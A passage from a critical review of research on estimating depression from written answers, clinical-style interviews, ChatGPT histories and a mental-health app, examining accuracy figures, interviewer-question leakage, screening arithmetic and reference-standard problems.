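One response is to avoid training on questionnaire scores, as Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) did in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, using the answers from Gu and colleagues' new sample. They averaged the embeddings of words or statements that express good mood, did the same for depression, and drew a line between the two averages. An answer's score is its position along that line. The highest correlation they report for depression is 0.87, from the shorter answer formats. Paragraph-length answers gave lower correlations.

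The method still depends partly on questionnaires. Some of the lines came from items in depression questionnaires, including the CES-D, and the researchers judged the results by how well they correlated with questionnaires. Watson and colleagues' method has a similar restriction, because it keeps a text score only if the score adds information about depression as the rating scale defines it. It could therefore discard a text about something the scale leaves out.

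A stronger response is to compare both written answers and questionnaires with a separate standard. Sikström, Valavičiūtė and colleagues (2024), in *Question-based computational language approach outperforms rating scales in quantifying emotional states*, asked 297 people to write about a time when they had experienced depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony, without naming the emotion. Another 434 people read these accounts, described the writer's state in five words and completed four rating scales on the writer's behalf, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Software then used either the five words or the scale totals to work out which emotion the writer had been asked to describe.

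When the readers weren't health professionals, the software was right 64% of the time with the words and 44% with the rating scales. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. The correct answer came from the instructions given to the writers, so this comparison doesn't favour rating scales as a test against the PHQ-9 would.

The comparison may favour words, though, because a reader who thinks an account is about anxiety can simply write "anxious". The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 instead measure how often symptoms occur, and many people have symptoms of both anxiety and depression. The rating scales were weakest at telling the two apart. Using the scales, the software identified only 2% of the anxiety accounts. It identified 88% of the depression accounts, compared with 74% using words, but this was partly because it chose depression too often. When it chose depression using the scales, it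 was right only about half the time.

The software also did worse with the 26 individual rating-scale answers (30%) than with the four totals (44%), even though the totals are sums of those answers. This suggests that it didn't make good use of the ratings. In this study, a few words identified the emotion in a story better than this analysis of rating scales did, but that doesn't show that words are better at detecting depression in the person who writes them.

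For depression itself, the figures on sick leave and healthcare visits allow a rough test of whether the written text and the PHQ-9 measure exactly the same thing and differ only in how noisy they are. If so, each correlation for the text should equal the PHQ-9's correlation multiplied by √(0.66 / 0.85), where 0.66 and 0.85 are the retest correlations of the text and the PHQ-9. That gives 0.26 and 0.19 for the two periods of sick leave and 0.31 for healthcare visits. The actual correlations were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.32.

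The text therefore behaved like a noisier version of the PHQ-9. If it had captured something important that the questionnaire misses and that leads people to take sick leave or seek care, its correlations should have been higher than predicted. However, a sample of 145 is too small to rule out a modest advantage, and the model had been trained on PHQ-9 totals. Kjell and colleagues point out that researchers could instead train software to predict behaviour or other outcomes without using a rating scale.

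## Scores taken from interviews and everyday conversation

When researchers ask people to write about depression, nearly all of the answer is about it. An interview covers more topics, and what a person says depends partly on what the interviewer asks. In everyday conversation, depression may never come up. Interviews and conversations give software more text than a single paragraph does, but a smaller share of it is relevant. Researchers usually still train the software to predict a PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 total.

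### The interviews that most studies use

DAIC-WOZ consists of 189 interviews with US veterans and members of the public in the Los Angeles area. Each participant sat alone in a room and talked for 5 to 20 minutes with Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. The interviews usually began with neutral questions, moved on to depression and post-traumatic stress, and ended with lighter questions so that nobody left in distress (Lee, Han and Woo, *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, 2026). A person in another room controlled Ellie, whose 191 prompts ranged from full questions to "uh huh".

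E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with 86 interviews in which Ellie ran without a human operator, for a total of 275. Researchers usually test their models on 47 of the DAIC-WOZ interviews or 56 of the E-DAIC ones.

Papers often call these clinical interviews, but the label attached to each one is the participant's own PHQ-8 score, not a clinician's diagnosis.

### How close the predictions come

An error of 3 or 4 points means little unless it is compared with the error from guessing. In *SIGMA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models on only the sound or only the video of the E-DAIC interviews. These models learned so little that they predicted roughly the average score for everyone, with an average error of 5.4 points. Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they based predictions on irrelevant questions, such as what the interview revealed about a participant's taste in food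 or music.

The table gives mean absolute errors in PHQ-8 points for models that use only text.

| Method | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results cited by Tieleman and colleagues | 3.55 | 3.85 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2.91 | 3.07 |
| Wu, Li and He (2026), in *EmoTrack* | 2.47 | 3.70 |
| Tang and colleagues | – | 3.36 |
| Irrelevant questions | 5.12 | 5.45 |

The lowest errors were about 3.6 to 3.9 points until 2025, and the 2026 methods have reduced them to between 2.5 and 3.7. But the test sets are too small to rank the newest methods. Wu and colleagues compared their model with a rerun of Lee and colleagues' method on the same 47 people. Their model's average error was 0.33 points lower, but the confidence interval ranged from 0.82 points lower to 0.16 points higher.

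Published errors can also be hard to reproduce. The published errors for two older methods on DAIC-WOZ were 3.78 and 3.80, but both methods averaged 4.44 when Wu and colleagues ran each five times from different random starting points. With only 107 training interviews, a model's accuracy depends a good deal on chance, so the result of a single run may be more accurate than the model's average.

A low average error doesn't guarantee good screening. Tang and colleagues' full model, which also uses sound and video, had an AUC of 0.89 for identifying people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, but at the usual cut-off its sensitivity was 59% and its specificity 90%. When averaged over five runs, its predictions missed 10 of the 21 people who scored 10 or more, because they were too low for people with moderate or moderately severe symptoms. Sound and video made almost no difference, as the full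 model's totals correlated at 0.995 with those of the text-only version.

### Symptom ratings and small local models

Lee and colleagues wanted a score that a clinician could inspect. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to rate each transcript from 0 to 10 on 23 separate questions. Eight questions covered the PHQ-8 symptoms, five covered features of language such as negative tone, and ten covered distorted ways of thinking, such as expecting disaster without evidence. They then used a linear regression fitted to 140 interviews to convert the 23 ratings into a PHQ-8 score.

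The eight symptom ratings alone were almost as accurate as all 23, with an error of 2.97 points on DAIC-WOZ compared with 2.91. Asking the model a single question about overall severity gave an error of 3.51, so breaking the task into parts seems to help. The results also depended somewhat on phrasing, and rewording the prompt raised the error to 3.22.

With this method, a clinician can see which ratings led to a high score, such as those for low mood and poor sleep, but not why the language model gave them. Some of the ratings were uninformative. The model rated 137 of 140 people at exactly 8 for how much they talked about themselves, and its ratings of slowed or restless movement had no significant relationship with people's own answers to that item. No clinicians checked the ratings. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* used the same interviews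 to compare language-model raters given five different instructions.

Some services would prefer to run a model on their own computers to keep transcripts on site. In *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, Ling and Chorney (2026) tested several open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on DAIC-WOZ. They had each model classify every transcript as depressed or not depressed, and repeated this ten times. The best accuracy was 67.7%. About 70% of participants in the corpus's training and development sets count as not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would have been slightly more accurate.

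One of the smallest models Ling and Chorney tested detected 92.9% of the depressed participants, but a model can do that by labeling almost everyone depressed. Their conclusion that current local models aren't adequate for clinical use is too broad, because their models answered yes or no without any fitting to PHQ-8 scores. Lee and colleagues and Wu and colleagues fitted the final score to real questionnaires, using larger open models that a clinic could also run itself.

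### What the interviewer's questions give away

A model can score well on the DAIC-WOZ interviews without using anything the participant said. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two types of model, with one version of each using only the participant's words and another using only those of Ellie, the virtual interviewer. They tested these on 35 interviews, 12 of them with participants classed as depressed.

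They measured accuracy with F1, which for one group is

2 × correctly flagged / (2 × correctly flagged + wrongly flagged + missed)

and averaged it over the depressed and non-depressed groups. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph-based model | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Ellie's prompts came from a fixed stock, but which ones she used depended on what the participant had just said. If someone said yes when she asked about a diagnosis of depression, she would ask follow-up questions, such as how long ago it was and whether the person still went to therapy. A model can therefore guess that a participant is depressed just by detecting these follow-up questions. The graph-based model drew most of its evidence from this part of the interview. The transformer's F1 stayed at 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's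 prompts, where these questions usually came, but fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

Flagging a participant only when both versions of the graph-based model agreed raised its F1 to 0.90, then the highest published result for text on this corpus. The published scores correspond to five mistakes in 35 interviews with the participant's words, four with Ellie's and three with both. A difference of one mistake is too small to show that Ellie's words are the better source, but it is a problem that the model could perform this well using her words alone.

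In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) looked for the same leak elsewhere. In 116 Italian interviews with human interviewers, a transformer reached an F1 of 0.98 using the interviewer's words and 0.79 using the participant's. Scores were much lower and more mixed on the 47 test interviews from DAIC-WOZ, where the transformer scored 0.53 with Ellie's words and 0.68 with the participant's, while the graph-based model scored 0.62 and 0.59. The leak therefore exists in several corpora, but the first results probably exaggerated how much it helps models classify new interviews.

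Leaving out the interviewer's words does not seem to make scores less accurate. Tang and colleagues found that the E-DAIC transcripts mistakenly included interviewer speech, which made up about 8% of turns in a typical interview. Removing it lowered their text model's error from 3.76 to 3.36 points. Wu and colleagues also got their lowest errors from participants' words alone.

Lee and colleagues included Ellie's questions in their prompt, so their results may depend on the leak, though how much is less clear. Wu and colleagues used the same 23 questions on participants' words only, with a different language model, and got an error of 2.82 on DAIC-WOZ, so the method doesn't appear to need Ellie's questions on that corpus. On E-DAIC, however, their error was 4.25, far above the 2.86 that Lee and colleagues reported for all 86 added interviews. Ellie's questions could explain the difference,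 but so could the different language model or the transcripts, which Lee and colleagues had corrected by hand.

Participants' answers can also reveal which questions they were asked. Someone who says they stopped going to therapy as a teenager reveals that Ellie asked about therapy and also discloses part of their psychiatric history. That history is useful, but a model that relies on it would do worse with people whose depression nobody has noticed yet, who are the people screening is meant to find.

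### Pooled results

Research on detecting depression from text relies heavily on two sets of interviews, DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. In the systematic review *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues found 129 eligible results, 73 of them from these interviews or related datasets. They pooled only one result per dataset to avoid counting the same people repeatedly, which left 50 independent studies.

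| Measure | Pooled result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 43 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 33 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 14 |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 71% | 16 |

These figures are probably optimistic because the reviewers took the best model from each paper that reported several. The studies also used different standards for who was depressed, including questionnaires, medical records and clinicians' ratings, so the pooled results don't show how well text detects diagnosed depression.

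The 80% accuracy is the least informative of the four figures. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers tried to use a model to detect depression from emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their care teams. The model was 92.5% accurate but found only 13% of the depressed patients. Only 127 of the patients were depressed, so labeling every patient as not depressed would have been 97% accurate.

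### Social media and ChatGPT histories

Fisher and colleagues left out studies that relied only on social media, partly because many of them are circular. In those studies, annotators judge from the posts who is depressed, and a model then predicts those judgments from the same posts.

Studies that compare posts with real questionnaire scores have found much weaker relationships. According to Tieleman and colleagues' summary, one study of 120 people found correlations of 0.36 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages. A larger Facebook study found a correlation of 0.39, though only among White users. These correlations account for 8% to 15% of the variation in scores.

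People may be more open with a chatbot than on Facebook. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed the PHQ-8. About a quarter of the participants (195) scored 10 or more.

On average, 5.7% of these 195 people's ChatGPT conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others, and 14.2% took place between 11pm and 5am, compared with 9.7%. They also used words such as "I" and "me" more often.

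The differences were too small to identify individuals. The best model had an AUC of 0.591, where 0.5 is guessing. It detected 48.7% of the people who scored 10 or more. Of those it flagged, 34.1% had such a score, compared with about 25% if people were flagged at random. In a sample this size, the model would flag about 279 people, of whom 95 scored 10 or more, and miss another 100 who did.

The result may understate how well ChatGPT histories can predict PHQ-8 scores. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks, whereas the typical participant had used ChatGPT in 13 different months, and fewer than 4% of all the conversations were about mental health. The best model was also simple, based on counts of words in fixed categories. A fine-tuned language model limited to recent conversations might do better, although participants who had used ChatGPT in the last two weeks typically had only seven conversations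 from that period.

### Conversations with a mental health app

Tieleman and colleagues got much better results from conversations with Ash, which people use specifically to talk about how they feel. All seven researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and own shares in it. The company funded the study and has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring. Neither the conversations nor the training code is public, so other researchers can't check the results directly.

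The study included 3,953 people who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in their first week. The typical user had 80 messages. PHQ-9 scores were high, averaging 16, and 81.8% of users scored 10 or more.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on data from 3,111 of these users, used another 420 to choose between versions of the model, and kept 422 for the final test. Because low scores were scarce, they added 2,413 users with pseudo-labels (scores estimated by a model), including 521 whom Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below 10. For the final score, they averaged the scores from two models trained in different ways.

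On the 422 test users, predicted scores correlated with PHQ-9 totals at 0.67 and were off by 3.98 points on average. The AUC for identifying people who scored 10 or more was 0.88. The test used only real questionnaire scores, so any mistakes in the pseudo-labels could have made the model less accurate but couldn't have inflated its results.

Given the spread of scores, guessing the average for everyone would have produced an error of about 5.1 points, so the model reduced the error by about 22%. Gu and colleagues got a correlation of 0.69 from a single paragraph, in a sample with more varied scores. So a week of conversation, which people have anyway, seems to give software roughly as much information as the answer to one direct question.

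The pseudo-labels helped mainly with unusual scores. Without them, the standard version of the model had an overall error of 4.07, barely worse than the final version's 3.98. The error fell more, from 4.67 to 4.22, when each severity band counted equally.

The model's input included Ash's messages as well as the user's, and none of the versions the researchers compared used the user's messages alone. A leak like the one in DAIC-WOZ is therefore possible. If Ash responds to signs of severe depression in a recognisable way, the model could partly be scoring Ash's replies. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone contained some information about users' PHQ-8 scores. Such a leak might not matter while Ash stays the same, but an update that changed its replies could also change people's depression scores.

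### The pull toward the average

The model rarely predicted very low or very high scores. The table shows how often it placed the 422 test users in the correct severity band.

| PHQ-9 band | Users | Placed correctly | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 31 | 3.1 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 46 | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 54 | 3.1 |
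| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 51 | 5.0 |

Of the 29 people with minimal symptoms, the model placed 18 in the mild band, nine in the moderate band and one in the moderately severe band. As with written answers, uncertain predictions fall closer to the average. For a calibrated model, the average prediction for people whose actual score is y is

average + r² × (y − average)

With an average of 16 and a correlation of 0.67, people who score 2 would get a prediction of about 9.7. The extra low scores in training probably reduced this pull toward the average somewhat, but didn't remove it.

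This limits the model's use for monitoring. Someone who recovers fully, going from 18 points to 2, would probably still appear to have mild depression. The researchers acknowledge that a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 generally counts as clinically meaningful, which is close to the model's average error. They also tested each person only once, so they haven't shown that the estimates track changes in a person's symptoms over time.

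### When the form and the conversation disagree

Tieleman and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent errors come from the questionnaire. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 750 users' PHQ-9 answers with their conversations and look for direct contradictions, such as a user who ticked "not at all" for sleep problems and then described sleeping badly. It flagged 10.1% of the transcripts as contradicting the score. The figure was 33.3% for people in the minimal band, 20.6% in the mild band and at most 7.5% in each of the others.

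Some people may have rushed through the form. Thirteen of the 51 people in the minimal band answered "not at all" to all nine questions, which is unusual but not impossible for someone who has just signed up for a mental health app.

The form may still be right when a conversation contradicts it. The questionnaire covered the two weeks before people started using Ash, and the conversations took place afterwards. People also go to Ash to discuss their problems, so someone with few symptoms may sound more troubled than they usually are. The judge was a language model, and the researchers don't compare its verdicts with a clinician's.

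Even if every contradiction were a mistake on the questionnaire, two thirds of the minimal scores would be unaffected. Questionnaire errors therefore can't be the main reason the model correctly classified only one of the 29 people in that band.

### What would happen in screening

At a cut-off of 10, the model had 92% sensitivity and 64% specificity, and 91% of the people it flagged had scored 10 or more. The 91% is high mainly because 80% of the test users had such scores, so flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time.

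Suppose a service used the model on 1,000 people, 10% of whom would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 92 | 324 | 416 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 576 | 584 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 92 of the 416 flagged people, or 22%, would have a high PHQ-9 score.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in a very different population. The specificity is uncertain because only 83 test users scored below 10, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 73%. The test results give little reason to expect higher specificity in the general population, even though most people there have few symptoms and should be easier to tell apart from people with depression, because the model wrongly flagged 10 of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms. People who aren't seeking help might also say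 much less about their mood, which could lower sensitivity.

The calculation also assumes that the PHQ-9 is always correct. If instead 10% of people had major depression and the PHQ-9 detected it with 85% sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 48% of everyone. Only 17% of those flagged would have major depression, compared with 39% of those flagged by the PHQ-9. These figures assume that the model's errors in reproducing PHQ-9 results are unrelated to who is depressed.

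Tieleman and colleagues point out that a service could reduce false alarms by raising the model's cut-off. If predictions are roughly normally distributed in both groups, an AUC of 0.88 allows about 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At that cut-off, 30% of the people flagged in the first example would have a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, but the model would miss 20 of the 100 high scorers instead of 8.

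### Estimating depression without asking

The best argument for passive estimates is that people stop filling in questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of eight digital health studies with more than 100,000 participants in total, half of whom stopped taking part within 5.5 days. In another study they cite, people who were more depressed at the start tended to drop out earlier, and those who didn't improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner. A service that looks only at completed questionnaires may therefore overestimate how well its users are doing.

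An estimate from conversation adds no work for the user and can fill some of these gaps, but it can't help with people who stop using the app. Even at the start, the study had to exclude about a fifth of the 4,976 questionnaire scores that Slingshot AI collected, because the users had exchanged too few messages or hadn't completed the form. Since the model can be trained only on people who exchanged enough messages and completed the form, nobody knows how accurate it is for those who avoid questionnaires.

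Passive estimates also take away people's choice about being assessed. Someone who fills in the PHQ-9 knows that it is an assessment and can skip it or keep a symptom private, but someone who tells an app about a bad night may not expect to receive a depression score for it. Participants in DAIC-WOZ and the ChatGPT study gave informed consent. For the Ash study, an ethics board granted an exemption under American rules on research with existing data. That exemption covers research on past conversations, but it does not establish whether users have agreed to a running estimate of their mental health.

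Sehgal and colleagues argue that their model was too weak to justify screening people from their private histories without telling them. A more accurate model would remove that objection, but the lack of consent would still be a problem. Secret scoring could also make the estimates less accurate, because people who discovered it might become more guarded.

Because the model predicts only the PHQ-9 total, it also can't identify people who report thoughts of death or self-harm, which a clinician would need to know about first. In the Ash sample, 60.6% of people reported at least some such thoughts on the PHQ-9.

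A service could more defensibly ask users for permission, show them the estimate, and offer the PHQ-9 when the estimate is high or has risen. People would then know about the assessment, and those who completed the form would answer its question about self-harm directly. Some would refuse permission or ignore the form, so the service would still have some of the gaps that passive estimates are supposed to fill.

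## Accuracy against a clinical diagnosis

When a study treats the PHQ-9 as correct, software can at best match it. Showing that software detects depression better than the PHQ-9 requires an independent standard, such as a clinician's diagnosis.

An AI system can assess depression by interviewing someone freely, or by asking the items of an established questionnaire and scoring the person's own words. Software can also combine what someone writes with their ordinary questionnaire score. Evidence for one approach doesn't necessarily support the others. For instance, some symptoms may never come up in a free interview, a problem that a chatbot avoids if it asks about every symptom.

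### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, researchers have to give both tests to the same people and have them interviewed by a clinician who doesn't know either result. They also have to choose the cut-offs beforehand and recruit the kind of people a clinic would screen.

Such a study has to be large, because its result depends on the people whom only one test detects. Suppose that among 100 people with depression, both tests find 75, the software alone finds 15, the PHQ-9 alone finds 5, and both miss 5. The software's sensitivity is then 90% and the PHQ-9's is 80%. A study would need about 150 people with depression to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 10% of patients are depressed, clinicians would have to interview about 1,500 patients to find that many.

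Few studies compare free-text or conversational answers with a clinical diagnosis. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, reviewed 18 studies of chatbots and language models. Nearly all the depression studies used a self-report questionnaire as the reference, and only one also lists a review by psychiatrists. The paper gives sensitivities of 84% to 93% for depression and anxiety, but only one of the five studies in its chart of sensitivities is about depression. The others are about cognitive impairment, schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

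### Clinicians as tie-breakers

An early study used clinicians only to settle disagreements. Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales*, recruited 393 adults through social media. Each had a short spoken interview with a bot in the Aiberry app and completed a depression questionnaire. A model trained on earlier interviews conducted by humans then predicted the questionnaire scores, with a correlation of 0.73 and an average error of 3.3 points.

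When the model's score differed meaningfully from the questionnaire's, clinicians chose the one they preferred without knowing its source. The main result was that 90% of the model's predictions either agreed with the questionnaire or were preferred by the clinicians.

This figure counts the model as correct if it agreed with the questionnaire, or if the two disagreed and the clinicians sided with the model. If the model and the questionnaire had agreed for 70% of people and the clinicians had decided the rest by tossing a coin, both would have scored about 85%. The clinicians didn't check the cases where the two agreed, so someone who hid their depression from both the chatbot and the questionnaire would count as a correct result.

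UT Austin's press release, *AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression* (2024), overstates the study's findings. The study shows that the app can approximate a questionnaire score, but it didn't include diagnostic interviews, so it can't show that the app and the questionnaire detect depression equally well.

### A free interview by GPT-4

Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, compared an AI interview with questionnaires for nine disorders. They had previously recruited 550 people online, 50 for each disorder and 100 healthy controls. Of these, 303 returned for the interview, 248 with at least one disorder and 55 controls. Many reported more than one disorder, and 193 of the 303 reported a diagnosis of depression.

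GPT-4 conducted the interviews on a platform called TalkToAlba, and participants could type or speak. It began with open questions and formed a hypothesis about the participant's diagnosis. It then went through the DSM criteria for that diagnosis one at a time, asking follow-up questions where an answer was unclear. Finally, it estimated how likely the participant was to have each of the nine disorders, without showing them the estimates. An estimate of 50% or more counted as positive.

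The researchers compared these results with the questionnaires participants had completed in the earlier study, including the PHQ-9 with a cut-off of 10. They used participants' own reports of their clinicians' diagnoses as the reference standard. Participants mostly liked the interview, and 65% rated it very or extremely understanding.

Sikström and colleagues give conflicting accounts of their main result. In the abstract, they report that the interview agreed more closely with the diagnoses than the questionnaires did and had higher sensitivity and specificity. In the results section, they report no significant differences in agreement, except one for eating disorders that was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

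The table of results supports neither version. For depression, it gives a kappa of 0.54 for the interview and 0.50 for the PHQ-9, with a p-value of 0.04. This difference would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The differences for obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder would still be significant. The difference for eating disorders is not significant even before correction (p = 0.16).

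Other descriptions of the study also conflict. The conference abstract *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Interviewing of Mental Health* (Sikstrom, 2025) calls the results "non-significantly different" from those of rating scales. Lund University's press release, *AI-assisted interviews increase accuracy in diagnosing mental illness*, claims higher accuracy for eight of the nine disorders, but in the table the interview did better for six, tied for two and did worse for generalised anxiety disorder. The press release also says that Sverker Sikström, who led the study, founded the company Talk To Alba, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

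### Why the kappa of 0.54 can't be right

The paper also reports that the interview had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 45% for depression. Since 193 people reported a diagnosis and 110 did not, the counts would be roughly as follows.

| | Reported depression | No reported depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview positive | 143 | 60 | 203 |
| Interview negative | 50 | 50 | 100 |
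| Total | 193 | 110 | 303 |

The interview and the reported diagnosis agree for 143 + 50 = 193 people, or 64%. Given the totals in the table, chance would produce about 55% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.2, well below the printed 0.54. A kappa of 0.54 in this sample would require sensitivity and specificity of about 78% each.

Assuming that every participant was depressed would also have been right for 193 of the 303 people.

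The same calculation gives an even lower kappa for the PHQ-9, about 0.09, based on its printed sensitivity of 66% and specificity of 43%. In the pooled studies, its sensitivity and specificity were both 85% against semi-structured interviews.

The table may report raw agreement mislabeled as kappa. The printed kappas for obsessive-compulsive disorder and autism are 0.89 and 0.90. These are close to the raw agreement implied by the sensitivities and specificities for these disorders, which is 88% and 90%. The true kappas would be about 0.55 and 0.60. But mislabeling can't explain the depression result, because raw agreement there would be 0.64. At least one of the printed figures for depression must be wrong. No correction appears to have been published.

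The study can't support a claim that the interview detects depression better than the PHQ-9 until someone reconciles the figures. If the sensitivities and specificities are correct, the interview was slightly better, but neither test did much better than guessing.

### Self-reported diagnosis as a reference

The comparison would have a weak reference standard even if the figures were consistent. Participants said that a clinician had diagnosed them and that the diagnosis was ongoing, but nobody checked this or interviewed them again.

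A reported diagnosis doesn't always match current depression. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are depressed now, but only 50 of them have a diagnosis. Another 50 people have a diagnosis that they consider ongoing, although treatment has relieved their symptoms. A perfect test of current depression would identify the 100 people who are depressed now. Judged against reported diagnoses, it would appear to miss half the cases and wrongly flag 50 people, while asking people whether they had a diagnosis would appear perfect.

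This puts the PHQ-9 at a disadvantage because it covers only the past two weeks, so someone whose antidepressant is working should get a low score. In an interview, the same person can mention the antidepressant or the diagnosis itself. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that a few participants may have told the AI their diagnosis rather than describing their symptoms. For those people, the interview would test only whether GPT-4 could repeat the diagnosis they had given it.

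Some people without a reported diagnosis may have had depression that no clinician had noticed. If either test detected it, the study would count the result as a false positive, although finding such people is the purpose of screening.

### Whether less overlap is better

The interview's second advantage, according to Sikström and colleagues, is that its scores for different disorders overlapped less than the questionnaires' scores did. Depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.79 on the questionnaires but only 0.23 in the interview. The reported diagnoses themselves correlated at 0.44 in this sample, however, so the ideal correlation between scores isn't zero.

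That makes the questionnaires' correlation look too high and the interview's too low. But the three figures are not directly comparable, because a diagnosis is a yes-or-no label, and reducing a graded trait to two categories lowers its correlations. If each diagnosis divides a normally distributed trait near the middle, as it roughly does here, the correlation between the underlying traits is

sin(π × 0.44 / 2) ≈ 0.64

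By this estimate, the questionnaires overstate the overlap somewhat, and the interview understates it by much more.

Low correlations between scores for different disorders can also come from flaws in measurement. Random error in either score would lower the correlation. The design of the interview may have lowered it too, because GPT-4 settled on one hypothesis and then concentrated on checking it. Sikström and colleagues suggest that the interview may have missed depression when another disorder dominated the conversation. Missing a second disorder in this way would make the scores seem to separate disorders well.

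The overlap wasn't low for every pair of disorders, either.

| Correlation between depression and | AI interview | Questionnaires | Reported diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| PTSD | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Eating disorders | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The interview's scores for eating disorders and bipolar disorder overlapped with depression more than the questionnaire scores did, and far more than the diagnoses did. This is a particular concern for bipolar disorder, because treating it as ordinary depression can harm patients.

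A better test is whether each interview score correlates most strongly with the questionnaire for the same condition. By this test, the interview separated depression from anxiety to some extent, though the differences were modest. Its depression score correlated at 0.48 with the PHQ-9 and 0.24 with the anxiety questionnaire, while its anxiety score correlated at 0.38 with the anxiety questionnaire and 0.36 with the PHQ-9. The correlation of 0.48 is also lower than the 0.66 to 0.69 that Gu and colleagues obtained from a single written text, though their participants wrote the text and completed the PHQ-9 in the same session.

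### Psychologists who read the transcripts

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, October 2026) used new expert judgements instead of reported diagnoses. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Persian. The model had only basic instructions for 52 of them. The other 49 talked to PsyCIDRA, a more elaborate system that kept notes and could consult ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual.

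Two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which one. They didn't know which system had conducted the interview or its result. PsyCIDRA's decision on whether to propose a diagnosis matched theirs in 79.6% of its interviews, compared with 65.4% for the basic system.

The researchers also ran PsyCIDRA's diagnostic component on all 101 transcripts. It proposed a diagnosis for 42 of the 43 people for whom the psychologists had proposed one, and its first choice matched theirs for 29. But it also proposed a diagnosis for 19 of the 58 people for whom the psychologists had not. If used for screening, it would miss few of the people the psychologists identified but would send about a third of the others for assessment.

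These figures measure how well the software interprets a conversation, because the psychologists saw only what the AI interviewer had elicited. If the interviewer never asked about past episodes of mania, the psychologists and the software could agree on depression and both be wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The risk is more than theoretical, since the psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the basic system's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). The study covered mental disorders in general and did not compare the software with the PHQ-9.

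Other researchers have used actors, whose symptoms are known because they are scripted. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated 81% of symptoms correctly from the transcript of one simulated interview about depression. The 108 early-career clinicians who watched the recording averaged 79%. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (2026) used ten patients played by actors. ChatGPT's total scores on the Hamilton scale, a clinician-rated measure of depression, were close to the experts', but its ratings of individual symptoms were less accurate.

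Using actors lets researchers check every rating, but a script may present symptoms more clearly than a patient would. No study up to late 2026 appears to have given the same people a free-form AI interview and the PHQ-9, then compared both with separate interviews by clinicians who knew neither result.

### Questionnaire items asked in conversation

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with the PHQ-9 in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*. They adapted the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen, a seven-item questionnaire, for ChatGPT. ChatGPT asked ten fixed questions, people replied in their own words, and ChatGPT scored each item from 0 to 3. For self-criticism, for example, it asked whether people had become more critical of themselves, whether they blamed themselves for their shortcomings, and whether they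 worried that bad events were their fault.

The participants were 115 adults who had visited a university-affiliated psychological centre in Zhengzhou, China, where a psychiatrist on duty diagnosed 28 of them with depression. Participants returned within 48 hours to complete the ChatGPT assessment and the PHQ-9 in varying order, guided by assistants who didn't know the diagnoses. A psychiatrist's diagnosis is a much better reference than a self-reported one, although these psychiatrists followed national guidelines in routine practice rather than using a standardised research interview.

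The table gives results for several cut-offs.

| Test and cut-off | Depressed people found, of 28 | Others wrongly flagged, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 3 or more | 25 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, 4 or more | 22 | 2 |
| PHQ-9, 5 or more | 20 | 12 |
| PHQ-9, 8 or more | 8 | 2 |
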